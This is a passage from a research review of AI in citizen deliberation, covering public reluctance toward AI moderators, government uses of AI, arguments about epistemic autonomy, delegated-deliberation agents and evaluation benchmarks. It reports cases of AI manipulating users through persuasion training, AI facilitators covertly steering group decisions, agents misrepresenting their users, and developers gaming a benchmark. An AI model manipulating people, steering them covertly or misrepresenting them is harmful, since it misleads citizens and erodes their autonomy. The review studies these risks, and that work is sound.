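Respondents were especially wary of using AI to handle information and arguments, such as by summarizing contributions and combining opinions. Researchers have their highest hopes for AI in these tasks, which make up most of an AI mediator's work. Respondents rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is less suited to it.

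The survey also asked people why they had no interest in an AI-run session. Of the 761 who rated at least one such session 1 or 2, 45 percent mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with humans.

### Who reacted most

How much AI reduced people's willingness to take part depended heavily on what they already thought of it. Each extra point of perceived AI risk, on a 7-point scale, increased the drop by 0.13 points. Someone two points more worried than average would be about 0.56 points less willing to take part when AI took over a task, while someone two points less worried than average would be hardly less willing. The drop was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, had used it more, or thought it could develop humanlike qualities such as a sense of humor. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

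Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", separate from the familiar gaps in participation by education or income. They may be right, but they report interactions only with attitudes and experience. If people with less education are also more worried about AI, the new divide would partly overlap with the existing education gap.

A modest average drop in attendance can change the make-up of a group considerably if it occurs mainly among people who are worried about AI. Suppose organizers invite 1,000 people, half of them worried about AI, and 470 would come if a human moderated, 235 from each half. With an AI moderator, 235 of the unworried people still come but only 165 of the worried ones. Total attendance falls from 470 to 400, and the worried people's share of the group falls from 50 to 41 percent. Quotas for age and education wouldn't necessarily correct this, but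 a quota for attitudes to AI would, as long as enough worried people volunteered to fill it. The loss would matter most in a deliberation about AI, or about a topic such as automation or surveillance on which views of AI affect people's opinions.

### Saying yes in a survey and turning up

Expressing interest in a survey is easier than giving up several days to take part. For a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. According to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, 734 of them filled in the questionnaire, and 24 percent of those wanted to attend, or about 2.5 percent of the people invited. The Finnish Citizens' Parliament drew 2,333 volunteers from 30,000 invitations, or about 8 percent. Both figures are far below the 40 to 47 percent in the German survey. The few people who do take part may care so much about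 politics that an AI moderator hardly matters to them, or it may put them off as easily as it does everyone else.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest observing whether people accept a real invitation. Organizers could do this at little cost by changing one sentence in the letter, telling a random half of recipients that a person will moderate and the other half that AI will. The German penalty reduced the number of willing people by about 16 percent. The same proportional drop would have cut the Finnish response rate from 7.8 to about 6.6 percent, a difference organizers would almost certainly detect with 30,000 letters. They would probably miss a drop of that proportion with 7,000 letters and the Swiss response rate.

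A second survey experiment gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about a conversation with a political campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Their willingness to take part did not detectably depend on whether a human or a chatbot would conduct the conversation. But on 7-point scales, they rated using a chatbot as less acceptable by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and they thought worse of the organization behind it by about half a point.

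Talking to a campaigner is different from joining a mini-public, but the study designs could also explain the different results. Each person in the campaign study read only one description, whereas the German respondents read about both human and AI facilitators and could hardly avoid comparing them. An invitation to a real event normally mentions only one kind of moderator, so the campaign study is more realistic in this respect. If its result holds for deliberation, using AI might reduce trust in the organizers but leave attendance much the same.

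AI might attract some people who usually stay away. In Britain, the more people tended to avoid political conversations, the more favorably a chatbot affected their willingness to take part, compared with a human. The American data showed the same pattern, but it could have been due to chance. This possibility deserves a direct test because people who dislike arguing about politics are hard to recruit for any deliberation.

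### People who have seen or used an AI facilitator

The German respondents were judging an idea. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project with the researchers Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, comes closer to experience with two preregistered studies, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The first showed participants a heated online exchange written by a language model, followed by a message from a facilitator. The message was labeled either "AI" or "human", but the text was the same, so any difference in the ratings came from the label.

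Participants rated the AI lower on both warmth and competence, although the researchers had reason to expect that people would see it as cold but capable. Participants preferred messages that acknowledged feelings, connected the two positions or encouraged each side to take the other's perspective, and they liked appeals to community norms least. Those exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it than those who were not. The second study, still under way, pairs people who disagree for a live text conversation. One AI agent steps in when the exchange becomes unproductive, and another invites the quieter person to say more. The study should show whether the more popular messages also improve a conversation.

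The preference for humans extends beyond facilitation. *Can AI Enhance People's Support for Online Moderation* reports six preregistered experiments with 6,728 people in three countries. Participants saw humans as more just than AI when moderating, writing or recommending online content, although the researchers had predicted that people would view AI more favorably.

People who have joined a discussion with AI are often more positive about it. In *Beyond Moderation*, an AI wrote consensus statements for participants to vote on between rounds of discussion and suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations, especially those who started with the most extreme views. Participants in the charity experiments also tended to prefer having an AI facilitator.

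### Reluctance before and satisfaction after

These findings are compatible, partly because different people answer the questions. In the example of 1,000 invitations, suppose 400 people come to the AI-run event and 360 of them enjoy it. The organizers can accurately report that 90 percent of attendees were satisfied. That figure leaves out the 70 people who would have come for a human moderator, because only attendees are asked for feedback.

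The studies also made different comparisons. The German participants compared AI with a human, while those in the charity experiments compared it with no facilitator. Someone can reasonably prefer a human to an AI and an AI to nothing. The Finnish experiment compared automated moderation with human moderators among people who attended, and the share who were at least fairly satisfied was ten percentage points lower with the software. This fits the German participants' expectations fairly well.

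Experience with AI facilitators may also change people's minds about them. A person who imagines a machine judging her opinions may find that it only posts a short recap every few minutes. If so, reluctance should fade as AI facilitators become familiar, but each event would still have to recruit people who had never used one. To tell whether attendees changed their minds or were more open to AI from the start, researchers would need to ask everyone they invite about AI beforehand, follow up with those who decline, and ask attendees the same questions again afterward.

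### What people would let AI do

Reluctance also depends on how much power the AI has. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs public consultations about AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. When asked how they would most like community decisions handled, 49.7 percent chose to decide themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Another 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4 percent wanted another person to. On some matters, including local services and local spending, more people wanted help from AI than from humans.

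Participants made a similar distinction about AI mediators. While 38 percent said that AI should look for common ground whenever this might be useful, only 13.5 percent would base new policies or rules on what it found. Participants seem more willing to accept a mediator's statement as a draft than as a final result.

The survey's participants came from an online research platform and two thirds were under 35, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. Some questions also lacked a comparison. 77 percent said they would be more inclined to participate if an AI gave them a personal report on what a community decision would mean for their household, but a report written by a city employee might appeal to them just as much. Nearly half said a main barrier to having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything, and a better moderator can't solve that problem.

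### Which tasks governments have given to AI

In actual consultations, AI mostly works out of participants' sight. In *EU civic engagement*, written for the European Parliament's technology panel, Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 digital tools for citizen participation and examined 11 cases in detail. Most of the tools used no AI. Those that did typically used it to transcribe speech, translate, group similar comments or summarize them after people had finished contributing. Bådum and colleagues conclude that it has not yet been shown that AI can radically improve citizen participation.

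The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examined 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. Most were pilots or one-off projects, often by local governments. The most common uses were analyzing citizens' contributions, answering their questions through a chatbot, and translation. Analyzing contributions is close to what the German respondents least wanted AI to do. Most participants may never notice it, in which case it would not reduce attendance unless the press reported it. The OECD recommends telling people how a process uses AI and offering alternatives for those with limited digital access.

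The chapter on these cases, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, warns that they may not be typical. The OECD found them through desk research, so they probably overrepresent projects that organizers were proud enough to publicize.

One case in the European Parliament study is France's citizens' convention on end-of-life care, held in 2022 and 2023. A tool called Panoramic AI provided information about the convention, using a language model linked to a set of documents. Bådum and colleagues find this promising for making results accessible to the wider public, but describe the evidence as limited. They also note that a language model may give different people different information.

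The study describes Stanford's deliberation platform as typically producing summaries or consensus statements, but the platform's developers describe it differently.

### Laptops on the tables in Siegen-Wittgenstein

The study's best-documented use of a language model was in Siegen-Wittgenstein, a rural district in western Germany. In 2024 the district held ten conferences to find out where it should direct social spending. Between 30 and 90 people came to each, including residents, local politicians, care providers and youth workers. They talked at three tables, with humans moderating. With each group's consent, the organizers put a laptop on the table running DeliberAIde, a tool that transcribes and anonymizes a discussion, then uses language models to summarize and analyze it. The organizers explained how the AI worked and said they would erase the audio afterward.

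The district reported that automatic notes saved a lot of time, let staff concentrate on the conversation and reduced the influence of a note-taker's own views. The discussions led to proposals on transport, childcare and health care. The software had difficulty with regional dialect and background noise, and it produced more material than staff could easily handle. Dialect errors also raise a fairness concern because they mainly affect dialect speakers, who may be older or less educated than the rest of the group.

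All these findings come from the district's feedback. Bådum and colleagues report no test of the summaries against human notes, so the claim that the software reduced bias remains an impression. They don't report how many people refused to let the software record them, spoke less freely because of it, or stayed away. The case also can't show whether the proposals would have been different without AI.

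Participants' only contact with the software was giving consent. The study doesn't mention any opportunity for them to read and correct the summary of their table's discussion. Bjørn Bedsted, one of its authors, sees summarizing as the main danger of AI in citizen participation. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Can digital tools revive European democracy?*, he argues that citizens are supposed to negotiate and define the outcome of their discussions themselves, and that an AI that synthesizes the outcome takes that role away from them. By the same logic, he says, AI could replace elected politicians.

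His objection is strongest when officials treat an AI summary as the citizens' conclusion. It is weaker when the summary is only a record of what people said, because someone has to write that record anyway and human note-takers also leave things out. It is weaker still when participants can criticize and reject the text, as in the Habermas Machine experiments. Siegen-Wittgenstein could have added a simple version of this step by projecting each summary at the end of the session and asking the people at the table what was missing or wrong. Counting the corrections and recording whose contributions needed them would also have provided the evaluation that the case lacks.

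## Epistemic autonomy

Bedsted's objection to AI summaries would stand even if every summary were accurate, because he thinks citizens should work out the result themselves. Other critics worry that good results could hide harms to epistemic autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs through reasons she can assess and endorse. Suppose a woman spends an hour discussing a pension reform with an AI advisor. Afterward she does better on a knowledge test, is satisfied, and holds the opinion she would have reached in a Deliberative Poll. Those measurements would not reveal whether the advisor persuaded her by playing on her fear of poverty, or whether she can explain why she now supports the reform.

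The harm could take the form of manipulation, dependence on the AI, a loss of skill, or too much influence for one supplier.

### Manipulation

1. Getting people to reason badly wrongs them, even if they end up with a true belief.
2. AI systems used in deliberation get some people to reason badly.
3. Using these systems therefore wrongs some participants, even if all their resulting beliefs are true.

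Premise 2 is empirical, and testing it requires a definition of manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) counts an AI's output as manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. The paper acknowledges that real persuasion often mixes the two. For example, a fitness coach might cite good medical evidence and also shame a client about his body. The paper also separates harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome.

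Many philosophers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that this leaves out familiar cases such as nagging and guilt trips, because people usually notice them and still deliberate about whether to give in. It also describes a different account, from Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025), in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, a misplaced emotion, or a choice against one's own better judgment.

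Noggle's account fits chatbots better, because they persuade mainly with factual claims. Someone who weighs these claims is using her reason, but if they are false or selected to hide the other side, her reasoning leads her into a mistake. Training a model to send the reply that will probably change opinion most makes such mistakes likely, because it rewards a persuasive bad reason as much as a good one. This can happen without anyone intending it. Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires intent, but Michael Klenk thinks it is enough to disregard whether one's influence reveals good reasons to the other person, as developers who train a model this way seem to do.

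Premise 1 also has critics. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, so she keeps her autonomy. One answer is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their own ends. A voter who wants lower energy bills, and supports a policy because of a false claim about its cost, chooses freely but works against her own aim. This answer is weaker when the belief is true and only the method of persuasion was bad. The best reply is then probably that the same method could just as easily have persuaded her of a falsehood, as happened when ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories.

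### Dependence

1. If a person believes something only because an AI told her, she has no reasons for it that she can assess.
2. Many people accept what an AI tells them about politics without understanding the reasons.
3. These people therefore lose some epistemic autonomy, even when the AI is right.

The second premise is again the empirical one. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed an AI's recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning. Deference can evidently harm decisions, but the experiment doesn't establish how common it is in political discussion. The persuasion experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, and either deference or understanding could have moved them.

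The first premise is too strong, because all learning relies on others. Hardly anyone has measured the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and participants in a Deliberative Poll take the experts' figures on trust. A person can have good reasons to trust a source even if she can't check what it tells her. In a Deliberative Poll, she can watch experts challenge each other, which gives her some evidence about whom to trust. She gets much less evidence from a single chatbot that sounds equally confident about everything.

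What a participant takes on trust from an AI also matters. She can accept its estimate of what a pension reform will save and still decide for herself whether the saving justifies a later retirement. But if she accepts its verdict that the reform is worthwhile, she has let the AI make the judgment that organizers invited her to make.

AI can also give people more reasons to consider. ArgumentBot led groups to mention more distinct arguments, and anyone can ask a chatbot for the strongest objection to their view. Someone surrounded by people who all vote the same way may never hear that objection otherwise. So the dependence argument is strongest against systems that deliver conclusions, and weak against systems that supply considerations and let users weigh them.

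### Loss of skill

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, compare the abilities that deliberation requires to muscles, which weaken without exercise. They list self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (such as sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Their argument comes to this:

1. People keep these abilities only by practicing them.
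2. AI in deliberation takes over some of the practice.
3. People who deliberate with AI will therefore become less able to deliberate, even if every AI-assisted event goes well.

Both premises are empirical. To tell harmful tools from helpful ones, Chwalisz and colleagues use the scientist David Krakauer's test of whether an ability survives when the tool is gone. People who train with an abacus remain better at arithmetic when they no longer have it, so the abacus complements their ability. A tool competes with an ability if the ability declines once people lose the tool.

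Researchers have applied this test to schoolwork. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher in mathematics practice than students without it, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in trials with 1,222 adults. In the largest trial, people solved fraction problems with or without access to GPT-5, then did three more without it. Those who had had access solved 71 percent of these three, compared with 77 percent in the control group.

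How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the same trial, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The two groups had scored about the same on a pretest, but they chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who put in more independent effort improved more.

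These results make the argument plausible, but they concern fractions, not politics. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on AI and thinking skills is not yet established and that they often have to classify tools by deduction. They consider transcription and translation nearly harmless, think the benefits of a first-draft summary may outweigh the harm, and object most to handing over facilitation or the work of making sense of a discussion. Such deductions can be wrong. Chwalisz and colleagues count software that enforces rigid speaking times as a threat to facilitation skills, but on Stanford's platform the members themselves vote on when to move on, a decision a human moderator might otherwise make for them.

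The argument about disuse also applies less to AI moderators, because most citizens never take part in a mini-public and so have no such practice to lose. It applies more to everyday reliance on chatbots for political opinions, and to using AI in place of people who would otherwise have learned to facilitate. At least one use of AI has passed a short-term version of Krakauer's test. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an AI's questions prompted group members to reflect, and the groups argued better just afterwards, when they no longer had the AI.

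### Concentrated influence

1. People can judge for themselves only if no single party selects most of the reasons they hear.
2. If AI advisors and moderators become common, a few suppliers will select much of what millions of people hear about politics.
3. Those people will therefore be less able to judge for themselves, even if the suppliers try to be fair.

The first premise is about what independent judgment requires, and the second is an empirical prediction. One reason to accept the first is that mistakes are harder to notice when everyone shares them. Suppose 100 towns hold mini-publics on housing, and each briefing has a 10 percent chance of omitting an important argument. If each town prepares its own briefing, about ten towns will miss the argument, and people there can learn of it from the other ninety. If one model writes all the briefings and makes the same choice every time,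 there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 towns will miss it. The expected number of towns that miss the argument is the same in both cases, but in the second, no other town can correct the mistake.

Defenders of AI can reply, with good reason, that human moderators, briefing writers and experts also shape views. The shared booklet and experts probably influenced all the groups in Manchester. But an advisory committee can check a booklet before the event, and anyone can read it afterward. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that nobody can review the vast number of conversations people have with AI, and that a system can adjust its approach to each user during the conversation.

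Having several suppliers helps only if their models differ. In *DeliberationBench*, six models had similar effects on people's opinions. Kroner Dale and colleagues call this encouraging, and it is if the shared influence is good. But switching to another company's chatbot would offer little protection against a bad influence that all the models shared.

### Do Deliberative Polls preserve autonomy?

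Each of these arguments compares AI with something better, usually discussion among people. *DeliberationBench* makes the comparison explicit by using Deliberative Polls, which it calls "plausibly autonomy-preserving" on the grounds that participants change their minds mainly by recognizing reasons they endorse. Kroner Dale and colleagues present this as an assumption in their essay, and the evidence for it is mixed.

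The best support comes from Westwood's *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (2015), which studied a 2004 online Deliberative Poll where 284 Americans took part in five one-hour discussions. Westwood used the transcripts to record who spoke to whom and how well they justified what they said. People's opinions tended to move toward well-justified arguments that another participant addressed directly to them. Gains in knowledge and movement toward extremes explained much less of the change in opinion.

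Responding to a well-justified argument may not show autonomy. Westwood notes that a well-developed argument can also work as a cue, which people accept because it sounds impressive. Earlier research found that addressing someone by name makes a message more persuasive, even though a name gives no reason to agree. Westwood's data can't distinguish people who weighed an argument from people who were impressed by it.

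Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, tested five explanations for opinion change in Europolis: the kind of people who attended, gains in knowledge, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform, and the influence of experts and others at the event. The 348 participants had become more liberal on immigration, greener, and more favorable to the EU, although the organizers had chosen only immigration and climate change as topics. None of the five explanations accounted for these changes satisfactorily. This is only moderate evidence against the assumption that good arguments change opinions in deliberation, because Sanders had to measure the quality of discussion through participants' own ratings and could easily have missed a real effect.

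The answer may also depend on the issue. Analyzing the same poll, Smets and Isernia found that participants' beliefs about more technical matters, such as climate change, became more complex and nuanced, while deliberation on immigration strengthened the beliefs they already had.

Deliberative Polls protect autonomy with safeguards such as balanced materials and experts who disagree. But opinion change in a poll does not prove that people changed their minds for good reasons, so it is an uncertain standard for judging whether a chatbot respects autonomy.

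### Letting an AI deliberate for you

In the extreme case, people don't deliberate at all. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that votes on every piece of legislation according to its owner's preferences. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents already deliberate for people, though they don't decide any laws.

A Habermolt agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. The agent checks the open deliberations at intervals the user sets and joins those for which it has enough information. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements, and may add its own statement. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement. Users can edit everything, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

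When Low and colleagues analyzed the site, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions that agents wrote from stored information averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may have been expressing the model's usual view more than their users' views.

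Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. The others may have been content with what the agent wrote, or may never have read it. A revision also doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed her mind.

Future agents might be much more accurate. If they always reached the conclusions their users would have reached by deliberating, that would be awkward for supporters of Deliberative Polls. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the case for these polls also rests on what the public would think if it deliberated, not on what it thinks now. For the millions who weren't selected, a perfect simulation would be as good a guide as a poll.

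Delegated deliberation would do less for participants than deliberating in person. Chwalisz and colleagues object that a simulated public "learns nothing, listens to no one". Participants in the Dallas experiment were still following politics more closely a year later, and no agent can do that for its user. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated deliberation could change the people it represents, for example when they read the winning statement.

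A prediction also lacks the authority of a decision. A surgeon who could predict perfectly which treatment a patient would choose would still have to ask her, because the choice is hers and she has to live with it. Similarly, a citizen who is predicted to accept a tax after hearing the arguments still hasn't heard them, and can't explain to her neighbor why they should both pay.

There may be no single conclusion to predict. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it, so different fair procedures could lead the same people to different results. They would use AI syntheses to help people reflect, but warn against treating the syntheses as binding. Enríquez and colleagues, who favor AI facilitation, also want to keep language models at a distance from formal decisions. For a minor matter that would otherwise get no public input, such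 as a bus timetable, an agent's guess may still be better than nothing.

### Signs of autonomy that researchers could observe

Researchers can't observe autonomy directly, but they can look for some signs of it, the simplest being whether people can give reasons for their views. A week after the event, without help from AI, participants would explain their view and state the best argument against it, and opponents would grade how well they did. Since people can repeat a chatbot's phrases without understanding them, researchers should also test how participants respond when the facts change. Someone who supports a wealth tax because of the money it would raise should support it less after hearing that it would raise only half as much. If her support doesn't change at all, the revenue wasn't her real reason.

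Researchers could also test whether people notice when their views change. Participants in *DeliberationBench* reported whether the chatbot had changed their views. Comparing each person's report with their recorded answers would show how many had changed their views without noticing. People also forget their earlier opinions after talking to humans, so only a higher rate of unnoticed change with AI would suggest hidden influence.

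Another test is to tell participants exactly what the AI did, including any instructions to favor a side, and then ask for their opinions again. A participant who becomes less confident on learning that a chatbot argued for only one side is responding sensibly. If her view doesn't change, she may have good independent reasons for it, or the AI's persuasion may still be influencing her. Asking her which of the AI's arguments she still accepts, and why, would help to distinguish these explanations.

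To test for a loss of skill, researchers could randomly assign people to deliberate with AI, with a human moderator, or not at all. Some weeks later, everyone would discuss a new topic without AI, and coders who didn't know the assignments would score the discussions. The group that didn't deliberate is important because most citizens usually wouldn't deliberate otherwise. If people who had used AI did worse than those with a human moderator but better than those who hadn't deliberated, then deliberating with AI would have improved their skills, only by less than deliberating with a human moderator.

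Testing participants individually would not detect concentrated influence, because each might reason well from the same narrow set of arguments. To detect it, researchers would have to run the same deliberation with models from different suppliers and with human-written materials, and list the arguments raised in each. If people regularly raised an argument with one source and never with another, this would show that those using the second source had missed it because of the choice of supplier.

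## Which measures should serve as standards

Suppose a city plans a Deliberative Poll on housing and wants software to run the small groups. Its staff can't carry out every test that researchers have devised, and the tests they choose may give conflicting results. Participants might love a discussion in which one person talked half the time, or learn a great deal while the AI nudged them toward rent control. Which results should count most depends on the AI's role and on what the city would use in its place.

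### Outcomes, process and perceptions

Parisi and colleagues recommend judging AI facilitators separately on outcomes (what people know and think after deliberating), process (what happens while they deliberate, such as who speaks and what reasons they give), and perceptions (what participants report about the experience). In their charity experiments, the facilitators shifted some of the money without changing how much groups agreed. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the conditions in which this steering occurred. An organizer who measured only agreement would therefore have concluded that the facilitators had no effect, while choosing by trust alone would have favored a facilitator that steered.

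A good process doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Flechtner's AI agents scored about as well as humans on discourse quality, but their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) rose by less than a third as much. It rose most on a practical local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on contested ones such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden. He proposes three necessary but not sufficient conditions for deliberation: a good process, a rise in the DRI, and real variety of views at the start. In his small pilot study, agents given value profiles drawn from real citizens' survey answers started with more varied views than human assemblies, but their DRI didn't rise.

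Outcome measures can't replace process measures either. Two groups might each become one point more favorable to a new tram line, the first because one member answered the others' objections and the second because one member talked over everyone else, and their questionnaires would look the same. Niemeyer and colleagues make the general point that opinion change can result from group polarization as easily as from good arguments.

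Perceptions are the weakest of the three as evidence of quality. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged a chatbot unbiased when it validated their views and biased when it disagreed, although both chatbots were equally slanted. But participants can report things that a transcript can't show, such as remarks they decided not to make. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues coded 944 speeches from the EU-wide poll Europolis. Participants whose speeches scored lower were somewhat more likely to report that they had kept thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react (a correlation of −0.28).

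### The case for Deliberative Polls as a yardstick

People who disagree about a wealth tax will also disagree about which way a chatbot should move its users' opinions. *DeliberationBench* avoids this problem by using a procedure as its standard. Supporters and opponents may both accept that deliberation by a random sample of people, with balanced materials and competing experts, is a fair way to examine the tax. If so, they can compare a chatbot's influence with the results of that deliberation without first agreeing on the right answer.

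The main alternative is to have experts define the right answer and check whether people move toward it. That works for factual questions, such as how much a tax would raise, but on questions of value it replaces the citizens' judgment with the experts'. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* reports the objection that such standards risk being paternalistic, because they define quality independently of the deliberation and the participants' judgment.

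### Five objections to the yardstick

Hewitt and colleagues accept that no one can choose what goes into the briefing materials from a "view from nowhere". Suppose the booklet for a poll on the wealth tax discusses revenue and emigration but never mentions taxing inheritances instead. A chatbot that brings up this alternative may change people's opinions differently than the poll does, and it would then score worse on the benchmark. Organizers could find out how much such choices matter by having two independent teams write materials for the same poll and giving each version to a random half of the groups. If the halves reached different conclusions, the poll would be a poor standard on that issue.

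Results also become outdated, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. The problem is worst for fast-changing subjects such as chatbot design. People who deliberated about it in 2023 had hardly any experience of AI agents that send emails and make purchases.

All the data come from Americans. Data from Deliberative Polls held in many other countries could partly fix this. But more polls wouldn't settle whether the standard itself suits other cultures. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may have other ideas about which influences on opinion are desirable.

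An AI might also inform people better than the poll did. It can answer a question that no expert on the panel could, or cite a study published since the poll. If its users then move in the opposite direction from the poll's participants, penalizing it would be a mistake. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large divergence individually, with particular suspicion of those that benefit the company that made the model. An obvious example would be a chatbot that made people more supportive of light regulation for chatbots.

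The last objection is that a benchmark loses its value once developers train models to do well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The data behind *DeliberationBench* are public, so a developer has the answers. The developer could use the same kind of training that makes chatbots more persuasive to reproduce the polls' average shift on each of the benchmark's 65 proposals. The match would then show nothing about how the model influences people on other issues. Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target, but a warning won't stop a company that wants a good score. Keeping the results of some new polls secret until after the test would work better.

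Given these objections, past polls should be used to flag possible problems with a chatbot, not to rate its quality. A chatbot that shifts people's opinions in directions unrelated to the shifts in a poll deserves investigation, but one that matches the poll has passed only a weak test. The objections apply much less to a new Deliberative Poll in which some groups have a human moderator and others an AI, because all the groups get the same materials in the same week, and any gap in the booklet or outdated fact affects everyone. Deliberative Polls are therefore a better standard for AI moderators than for AI advisors, which can't be swapped into a poll in the same way.

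### Objections to particular measures

Agreement is the easiest result to measure and one of the worst standards. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* summarizes the objections that people who aim for unanimity may silence a minority or push it to conform, and that an observer can't easily tell reasoned agreement from surrender. Niemeyer and colleagues' ideal is agreement on which considerations matter. In Northern Ireland, for example, a unionist can accept that an Irish identity is a valid concern without sharing it. Enríquez and colleagues include "consensus formation" among the measures they want for deliberative AI, but also warn against premature consensus. Consensus makes sense as a standard for a committee that has to hire somebody by a deadline, but in a mini-public that advises a government, an honest report of a 60–40 split is more useful than a bland statement that everyone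 accepts.

Depolarization has a similar weakness. Suppose one party wants to close a bridge because engineers have found cracks in it, and the other wants to keep it open because of a false rumor that the engineers were bribed. If both parties move halfway toward each other, the partisan gap disappears, but half the people who were right have been persuaded to give up a correct view. A smaller gap is an improvement only if people also know more at the end. Less hostility between the parties is easier to defend as a standard, because people can dislike each other less without giving up a justified belief.

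At Europolis, scores on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) differed more clearly by class than by education. Gerber and colleagues found that people who described themselves as working class scored lower, by roughly half the typical difference between speakers. The gap was concentrated among participants from Southern, Central and Eastern Europe, and working-class participants from Central and Eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justifications at all. Neither years of education nor gender made a detectable difference. But Gerber and colleagues suspect that counting years failed to separate people with university degrees from everyone else, so the result doesn't rule out the common objection that the DQI favors educated speakers.

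The class gap could mean that the discussion gave these participants less chance to argue well, or that the index undervalues the way they argue. Giving credit for personal stories may not fix the second problem. In Europolis, people who gave sophisticated justifications also tended to tell stories, so counting stories would raise the scores of speakers who already scored well.

The DQI's bias toward fluent speakers matters more when an AI runs the discussion. If a developer trained an AI moderator to maximize the DQI, it could learn to call on fluent speakers and pass over the rest. Researchers should therefore report the index separately by class and education, alongside speaking time. They should also avoid relying on the DQI alone when a language model scores it, as one did for the main outcome in Li and colleagues' experiment.

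The DRI is less open to this objection because participants can give consistent answers without speaking well. Its weak point is the list of considerations. Researchers usually compile it from interviews and media coverage, with no standard method, so scores from different events are hard to compare. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* proposes having a language model write the statements from a large collection of news articles. This would save a lot of work and might cover more viewpoints than a few interviews. But if similar models wrote the list and moderated the discussion, both might overlook the same consideration, and the score would not reveal the gap. People should therefore write the list, moderate the discussion, or do both.

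### Measures for a moderator

An AI moderator does a job that people already do, so the fairest standard is a trained human moderator at the same event. The main outcomes should be knowledge and the change in the DRI. Moderators can plausibly affect the DRI, because Niemeyer and colleagues found that it rose most in forums that began with group building, in which participants got to know each other and set norms for the discussion. Software that starts with a recorded voice and a queue may do less group building.

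To assess the process, organizers need to record how long each person speaks and how often others respond to what they say. They should also compare net opinion change between the AI-moderated and human-moderated groups. A difference would help them decide where to look in the transcripts, but it wouldn't prove that the AI steered people, since the human moderators might have done so.

### Measures for a mediator

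Participants in a mediated process don't talk to each other, so speaking time is irrelevant. Scoring the mediator's statement with the DQI would be nearly pointless, because language models write polite, well-justified prose by default. Tessler and colleagues say they designed the Habermas Machine to combine opinions fairly and deliberately left out any check on what the opinions say. At a minimum, it should therefore combine opinions fairly, which researchers can test by measuring how much weight the statement gives minorities and how many of their distinct reasons appear in it.

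Endorsement comes second because, although a statement that most members reject has failed, one that they all like may only be well worded. Flechtner argues that the machine's results don't show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found wording acceptable to everyone. He recommends using the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to distinguish the two. An organizer without a survey team could instead have opponents grade each other's summaries.

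### Measures for an advisor

An AI advisor supplies most of the content of the conversation, so that content should be held to the strictest standards. The most important measures are the accuracy and balance of its claims, and what users know a week later without its help. Users' ratings of how much they learned or enjoyed the conversation should count for very little.

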